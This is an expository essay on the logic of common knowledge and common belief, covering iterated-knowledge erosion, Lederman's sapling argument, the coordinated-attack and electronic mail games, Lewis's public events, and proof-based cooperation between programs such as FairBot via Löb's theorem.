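Theorems about agreement and open betting assume that people have common knowledge of one another's opinions or actions. With partitions, we could determine what was common knowledge by tracing paths through the agents' cells. Without partitions, we can still move from any state to the states that some agent considers possible there, but we may be unable to move back. Let P*(w) be the set of states that can be reached from w in one or more of these steps.

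Everyone knows E at w if every state one step away is in E. Everyone knows that everyone knows E if every state two steps away is in E, and so on. So E is common knowledge at w exactly when P*(w) lies inside E. Common knowledge therefore behaves like the knowledge of a single agent with possibility function P*, and its axioms follow from the properties of P*.

### What a group inherits from its members

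P* is always transitive, because one walk followed by another is a longer walk. Common knowledge therefore satisfies positive introspection even if no member of the group does. If every agent satisfies truth, each state is one step from itself, so common knowledge satisfies truth as well. Agents who satisfy truth thus have S4 common knowledge, whether or not they also satisfy positive introspection.

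Negative introspection can fail for common knowledge. Suppose the ozone scientists have a colleague who always knows the state. At b, where the ozone layer is intact, it is not common knowledge that the layer is decaying. But the scientists consider a possible, where everyone would know that the layer was decaying and this would be common knowledge. So at b, the fact that decay is not common knowledge is not itself common knowledge. The group's possibility function is the same as the scientists' own.

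A group can also have better introspection than its members. On the twelve-position clock, truth and axiom B hold but both kinds of introspection fail. Because of axiom B, the ant can always retrace its steps, so P* is a partition and common knowledge satisfies S5.

S4-like agents can arise simply because players have incomplete information about one another's plans. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) describes agents who each know some of the other agents' strategies. Suppose Ann will turn left, but Bob doesn't know her strategy. In the paper's model, he also cannot rule out a state in which he does know it, so he doesn't know that he doesn't know which way she will turn. Negative introspection returns if all strategies are common knowledge, because there are then no more strategies for anyone to know.

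The same paper shows why further levels of knowledge can matter, using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. If Bob knows Ann's strategy, he can learn about his own cards from what she does. But Ann can make some moves safely only if she knows that Bob knows her strategy.

### Common belief

When beliefs can be false, w may lie outside P*(w), so the shortcut through public events needs a small change. People commonly believe E at w if there is a public event inside E that they all believe at w, whether or not that event contains w. For example, if two people both have the mistaken-belief function, they commonly believe {a} at b.

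Common belief among KD45 agents keeps consistency and positive introspection but can lose negative introspection. This can happen with only two agents and two states, as when Fred is sure that his son takes no drugs and a neighbour always knows the truth.

| True state | Fred considers possible | The neighbour considers possible | P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: the son takes no drugs | {a} | {a} | {a} |
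| b: the son takes drugs | {a} | {b} | {a, b} |

At b the two do not commonly believe {a}, because the neighbour knows that the state is not a. Yet Fred thinks that they do, because he is sure of a, and at a the neighbour would agree with him, would know that Fred agreed, and so on. So they don't commonly believe that they lack this common belief. Each has perfect introspection, but their common belief has the same structure as the belief in the silent-signal example.

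In *Common Belief Revisited*, Ågotnes (2025) works out exactly which principles still hold in a language whose only operator is C, for common belief. He finds that two weaker principles replace negative introspection.

If every agent's beliefs satisfy KD45, then C(Cφ → φ) is valid, which means that the agents commonly believe that their common beliefs are true. A KD45 agent is certain that it makes no mistakes, so if it considers v possible at any state, it also considers v possible at v. Let P*(w) be the set of states reachable from w in one or more steps, where each step leads to a state that some agent considers possible. Every state in P*(w) is therefore considered possible at that same state by at least one agent, so whatever the group commonly believes there is true there. The group's common beliefs at w may still be false at w, because w may not be in P*(w).

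The other principle depends on the number of agents. Suppose there are two agents, and the ant can walk from w to x, to y and to z. At least two of these walks must begin with a step through the same agent's possibility set, say Ann's. If those first steps lead to u and v, then by negative introspection Ann still considers v possible at u, so the ant can continue along either walk from u. So whenever the ant can reach three states, it can first reach a state from which it can still reach two of them. With n agents, the same is true of any n + 1 states it can reach.

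The two-agent version can fail with three agents. Suppose that at w Ann is sure that the state is x, Bob is sure that it is y, and Carol is sure that it is z, and that at each of those three states everyone knows the state. One step from w can lead to x, y or z, but no further step leads from any of these to a different state.

Ågotnes proves that every principle of common belief among n KD45 agents follows from consistency, positive introspection, these two principles and the rules that hold for any P. Andreas Herzig had wrongly conjectured that the counting principle was unnecessary, though it is unnecessary in a logic that covers groups of every finite size at once.

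The difficult part of the proof is dividing a model's single set of arrows, which represents common belief, among the agents. Ågotnes replaces each state with a cluster of copies, one for each arrow that leaves the state. One agent cannot tell the copies in a cluster apart. Another agent's arrows lead from each copy to a further cluster, where the two agents swap roles. Only the starting state needs the counting principle, which reduces the arrows leaving it to one per agent.

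Some authors also count w as reachable from itself, so that a common belief must be true. Ågotnes shows that the logic is then S4.

### How iterated knowledge wears away

Suppose two people look at the twelve-position clock and each can locate the hand to within one position. Let E be the event that the hand is not at 12.

| Claim | Positions at which it holds |
|---|---|
| E | 1 to 11 |
| Everyone knows E | 2 to 10 |
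| Everyone knows that everyone knows E | 3 to 9 |
| Three levels of "everyone knows" | 4 to 8 |
| Four levels | 5 to 7 |
| Five levels | 6 |
| Six levels | none |

Even if the hand is at 6, the farthest position from 12, the sixth level fails. Any event that leaves out part of the dial has an edge, and each further level moves the edge inwards by one position, or by h positions if the margin for error is h. The two people therefore have common knowledge only of what is true at every position. Their common knowledge satisfies S5 because its partition has a single cell.

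The same table can arise without any failure of positive introspection, although such a failure does make one person's knowledge of their own knowledge wear away in the same manner. Suppose Ann and Bob both have partitions, and therefore perfect introspection. Ann's cells are {12, 1}, {2, 3} and so on round to {10, 11}, while Bob's are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on round to {11, 12}. At every position, the states that at least one of them considers possible are that position and its two neighbours, so the table is exactly the same. Knowledge wears away here because Ann's cells cross the boundaries of Bob's.

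### The case against common knowledge

Lederman argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* that the same thing happens when people look at something in plain view. Two contestants in a game show each have a button. They can see a sapling and each other's faces, but they are not allowed to speak. If both press and the sapling is taller than 6 inches, they win $1,000,000. If both press and it is no taller than 6 inches, each pays $10,000. A contestant who presses alone also pays $10,000. The sapling is 70 inches tall, so they should obviously press.

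Suppose you and a partner each guess the height of a sapling, and your best guess is 70 inches. You each believe that the true height is within 6 inches of your own guess and that the other's guess is within an inch of yours. So you believe that the sapling is at least 64 inches tall. But your partner's guess might be 69, in which case he believes only that it is at least 63 inches tall. He might think that your guess is 68, which lowers the minimum to 62. Each further level of belief about the other's beliefs lowers the minimum by another inch, so the belief that the sapling is taller than 6 inches fails at the 59th level.

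Both contestants satisfy positive introspection, so the argument does not rely on its failure. To stop the argument from moving from one height to the next, both contestants would have to be perfectly precise around some height. If that height were 7 inches, they would have to recognise a sapling of 7.00001 inches as taller than 7. Another way to stop it is to suppose that each contestant knows exactly how the sapling looks to the other. Lederman finds this just as implausible, because two people's eyes make partly independent errors, but other philosophers have challenged his premise about perception.

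Lederman concludes that coordination does not depend on common knowledge. The contestants will press their buttons because they have been in many similar situations and expect other people to behave as people usually do. Economists often state theorems in terms of common knowledge only because this covers every case in one statement. For instance, a theorem may say that players with common knowledge of rationality never choose certain actions. In any particular finite game, a finite number of levels of knowledge about each other's rationality is enough to rule those actions out.

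More directly, if an event is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is. So it isn't common knowledge if anyone has the slightest doubt that it is. In real life such doubt is nearly always possible, since someone may not have been listening. Lederman imagines three people who hear an announcement while one of them closes his eyes by imperceptible steps. At the end the others think he may be asleep, so the announcement is no longer common knowledge, but they could not have noticed any single step that made the difference.

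This is a problem even for people who accept positive introspection for individuals. They may think that knowing something is the same state as knowing that you know it, but in a group, a hundred levels of mutual knowledge do not guarantee the next one.

Doubts about partitions add to the difficulty, because the standard theory of common knowledge assumes truth and both kinds of introspection, and real people may violate all three. Samet's agreement theorem partly avoids this problem because it needs only S4, but it assumes common knowledge of the agents' posteriors, so it doesn't apply if people never have such knowledge.

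### A matter of seconds

Uncertainty about time causes a similar problem. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, describe a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive, where the recipient does not know when it was sent. If Ann sends such a message to Bob, she knows two seconds later that he has it. But if it took two seconds, Bob has only just received it, and he thinks Ann may have sent it one second ago. He has to wait another second to be sure that she knows he has it. Further levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge take more time, so the message never becomes common knowledge.

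Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses traced this to the general fact that an event can become common knowledge only if everyone learns at exactly the same moment that it has. Because internet delays vary, nothing new that people say in a video meeting is common knowledge when the meeting ends. *Common knowledge revisited* centers on the resulting paradox that coordination seems to require common knowledge, which nobody can attain in practice.

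Gonczarowski and Moses respond by redefining common knowledge in terms of what each person knows at an event in that person's own life, rather than at a shared moment. When Ann sends the message, she knows that Bob, when he receives it, will know that Ann knew its content when she sent it, and so on without end. They count this as common knowledge even if the message travels by pigeon and takes seven or eight hours, provided that pigeons always arrive, so that the sending and the receiving either both happen or both fail to happen.

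The new definition still supports an agreement theorem. It also explains how two generals can attack together at sundown when a messenger is certain to arrive but may take one or two hours. The first general starts preparing when she sends the messenger, and the second starts when he receives the message. But the new definition coincides with the old one when knowledge does not change over time, so it does not help with the sapling example.

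People can also reach common belief without sharing the corresponding knowledge. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2024) describes two agents who look into a box one after the other, each seeing that the other has looked. The first agent sees the number 2, but someone secretly changes it to 1 before the second looks. Each assumes that the number has stayed the same and that the other saw what they saw. They therefore commonly believe that the number is below 3, even though they disagree about what it is and are wrong about each other's beliefs.

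### Being nearly certain

Common p-belief, which requires only a probability of at least p at each level, works well in a version of the generals' problem in which messages can get lost. Suppose each general's payoff is 1 for a joint attack, −2 for attacking alone, and 0 for staying in camp. Alice sends the message "I will attack at noon", which has a 99% chance of arriving. No number of replies could make the plan common knowledge, since the last reply might not have arrived. But if Alice attacks anyway, Bob does best to join her if he receives the message, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97.

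Whenever the message arrives, Bob is certain that it has and Alice is 99% sure, so both assign its arrival a probability of at least 0.99. Because this is true at every state where the message arrives, both also assign a probability of at least 0.99 to the event that they both assign its arrival at least 0.99, and the same bound holds at every higher level.

In the clock example, p-belief is less helpful. If each person assigns probability 1/3 to each of three positions, then for any p above 2/3, p-believing an event requires knowing it, so the table stays the same. For an event such as "the hand is in the right half of the dial", a wider margin for error lowers this threshold to just over 1/2. When the hand is at the edge of that half, people always seriously doubt the event, and each further level of reasoning about others extends the doubt inwards. The published version of *Uncommon Knowledge*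 suggests that people never have even approximate common knowledge.

That conclusion depends on what counts as an approximation. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, take an average over a whole event instead of looking at each state. For E to be (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event B, two things must hold:

- At most a share ε of B's probability lies outside E.
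- Each person can recognise some event that differs from B by at most a share δ of B's probability.

We can apply this to Ann and Bob's staggered partitions, with all twelve positions equally likely. Let both E and B be "not at 12". Ann can always tell whether the hand is between 2 and 11, and Bob can tell whether it is between 1 and 10. Each of these events leaves out one of the eleven positions in E, so E is (1/11, 0)-common knowledge on itself. On a dial with 1,200 positions, δ would be 1/1,199. Something close to common knowledge can therefore hold even when six levels of exact knowledge do not, and it still limits how far people's opinions can differ. However, because the measure is an average, it does not show the doubts of people near the edge.

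### When confirmations do harm

Extra messages can destroy common p-belief. In the electronic mail game, invented by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two computers automatically confirm every message they receive, including confirmations, until a message is lost. Suppose that only Alice can see whether conditions are good for an attack, and that attacking in bad conditions also loses 2. Her computer sends Bob a message if they are good. Bob thinks that conditions are usually bad, so he stays in camp if he hears nothing.

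If Alice receives no confirmation, either her message or Bob's confirmation was lost. Her message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because Bob's computer could send a confirmation only if the message arrived. Alice therefore thinks Bob is less than 50% likely to attack, and she stays in camp. If Bob receives her message but no reply to his confirmation, he reasons about her in the same way. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations, so they never attack.

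Without a confirmation system, Alice would have been 99% sure that her message had arrived. Her trouble is that she learns from a missing confirmation. If she were a silent-signal agent, she would overlook its absence, remain 99% sure and attack. Bob would then do best to attack whenever he received the message, and both generals would be better off because of her mistake.

Lederman thinks that people in this situation still coordinate very often, though less reliably than after a public announcement. He suggests that they treat it like the ordinary exchanges of messages they are used to, and expect others to do the same. It may also be rational for them to ignore the long argument, which assumes that each general expects the other to follow every step. A general who doubts this may have good reason to attack.

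### Public events

People often announce things that everyone already knows. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, a waiter tells a guest "It was my fault", although both already know it was. The announcement gives each of them further levels of knowledge about what the other knows.

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis proposed an account of common knowledge that starts with events of this kind. Roughly, people have common knowledge of a fact if some state of affairs gives everyone reason to believe that this state of affairs holds, and indicates to everyone both that everyone has this reason and that the fact is true. A loud announcement in a small room is an example.

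Bozdag and Roy (2025) use this account to answer a version of Lederman's sailboat argument. They accept that even ideal reasoners may lack the infinite series of levels, but argue that obvious facts can still be public in Lewis's sense. Lewis's sense seems closer to what people usually mean by "common knowledge".

Lederman objects to a related proposal, which requires only that people have reason to believe each level. Two contestants who had read his argument about the sapling would have reason to doubt that they had all the levels. The objection suggests that the sapling's being in plain view explains their behaviour, whether or not any levels follow from it. It does not show that they should not press their buttons.

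The averaging proofs of agreement may not apply under Lewis's account. They require an event that everyone knows whenever it occurs, and something public in Lewis's sense, such as a conspicuous sapling, need not provide one. So people may coordinate well on what is public in this sense without a guarantee that their opinions will match.

### Programs that prove things about each other

Two computer programs may be able to avoid these problems if each can read the other's source code. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each program does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program could be written to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. However, as Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), it would defect against a copy that differed only by a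 comment.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is a proof and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, although it may seem that they should get stuck, each unable to find a proof about the other.

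Löb's theorem states that if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA proves φ. The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then φ". If PA proves S, it also proves that S is provable, and therefore proves φ. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if S is provable, then φ is provable. By assumption, PA also proves that if φ is provable, then φ is true. Together, these imply "if S is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to S. So PA proves S and therefore, by the earlier step, proves φ.

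Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ is provable in PA, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. PA can prove this implication from the source code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves φ, so both FairBots cooperate.

### FairBot, state by state

Let the states be 0, 1, 2 and so on, with the possibility function P(n) = {0, …, n − 1}, and let K(E) mean "E is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA)". At 0, no state is possible, so everything is provable, including contradictions. State 0 represents the case where PA is inconsistent, which PA cannot rule out if it is consistent. At 1, PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent, because 0 is the only possible state.

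Truth fails at every state, since n is never in P(n). Consistency fails at 0, and negative introspection fails everywhere else. Positive introspection always holds. The Turing machine that Shin and Williamson described satisfied truth because its theory was true, but PA cannot prove that PA is true.

In this model, Löb's theorem is ordinary mathematical induction. Suppose E is true wherever it is provable. Everything is provable at 0, so E is true there. E is then true at every state possible at 1, so it is provable and therefore true at 1, and so on for every higher state.

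To find out what a program does, we start at state 0 and work up. PA can prove a claim about these programs only if the claim holds at every state. If PA's theorems are true, the programs actually do whatever they do at all sufficiently high states.

| State | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against a constant defector | PrudentBot against a constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
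| 1 | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | defects |
| 3 and above | cooperates | defects | defects |

At state 0, each FairBot can "prove" that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. At state 1, the only possible state is 0, where both cooperate, so each can again prove that the other cooperates, and both do. The same reasoning applies at every higher state.

Against a constant defector, FairBot cooperates at state 0, because everything is provable there, even that the defector cooperates. At state 1, FairBot considers only 0 possible. The defector defects at 0, so FairBot can no longer prove that the defector cooperates, and it defects at 1 and every state above. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, because FairBot cooperates at 0. The stronger system PA+1 can prove it, because it adds the axiom that PA is consistent, which excludes state 0.

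FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could safely defect against them. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with it and a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. If the opponent always cooperates, the second proof exists only at 0 and 1, where PA+1 is inconsistent. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

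### Cooperation without the truth axiom

The failure of truth helps determine what FairBot does. If each state were in its own possibility set, we would have to know what each FairBot did at a state before we could work out what the other did there. In a model with a single state that is in its own possibility set, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the programs' descriptions. False beliefs alone do not remove this ambiguity, because the mistaken-belief agent considers state a possible at state a. FairBot's action is unique here because every state possible at a given state has a lower number, so every chain of reasoning ends at 0.

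The chain can also end in defection. Suppose two programs each defect if they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate. Both defect at state 0, where everything is provable, and therefore at every higher state. FairBots cooperate because they look for a proof of cooperation and defect only if they don't find one.

However, FairBot cooperates with a constant defector at 0, so it avoids exploitation only if what PA proves about its opponents is in fact true. The two FairBots can cooperate without assuming that their proofs are reliable, but anyone who relies on FairBot has to assume this.

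Two FairBots can use different programming languages, and even formal systems that contradict each other, as long as both systems include a shared system strong enough to carry out the argument. Roughly like a public event for people, this shared system lets the programs coordinate through one finite proof instead of endless levels of reasoning about each other.

Barasz and colleagues do not think their results show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. The programs exchange source code perfectly, whereas people can read each other's minds only a little, and the proofs might take an impractically long time to find. No program does best against every opponent, since an opponent can always reward or punish an arbitrary feature of the program's code.

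Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes ways to make the idea more practical. Critch's version of FairBot considers only proofs up to a length k, and two copies cooperate if k is large enough. Other researchers have since checked cooperation proofs of this kind by computer. Alternatively, each program can simulate its opponent instead of looking for a proof, and occasionally act without simulating so that the two do not simulate each other forever. Levine lists as an open problem how large k must be in the proof-based approach, which will determine whether this kind of cooperation is computationally feasible for real programs.
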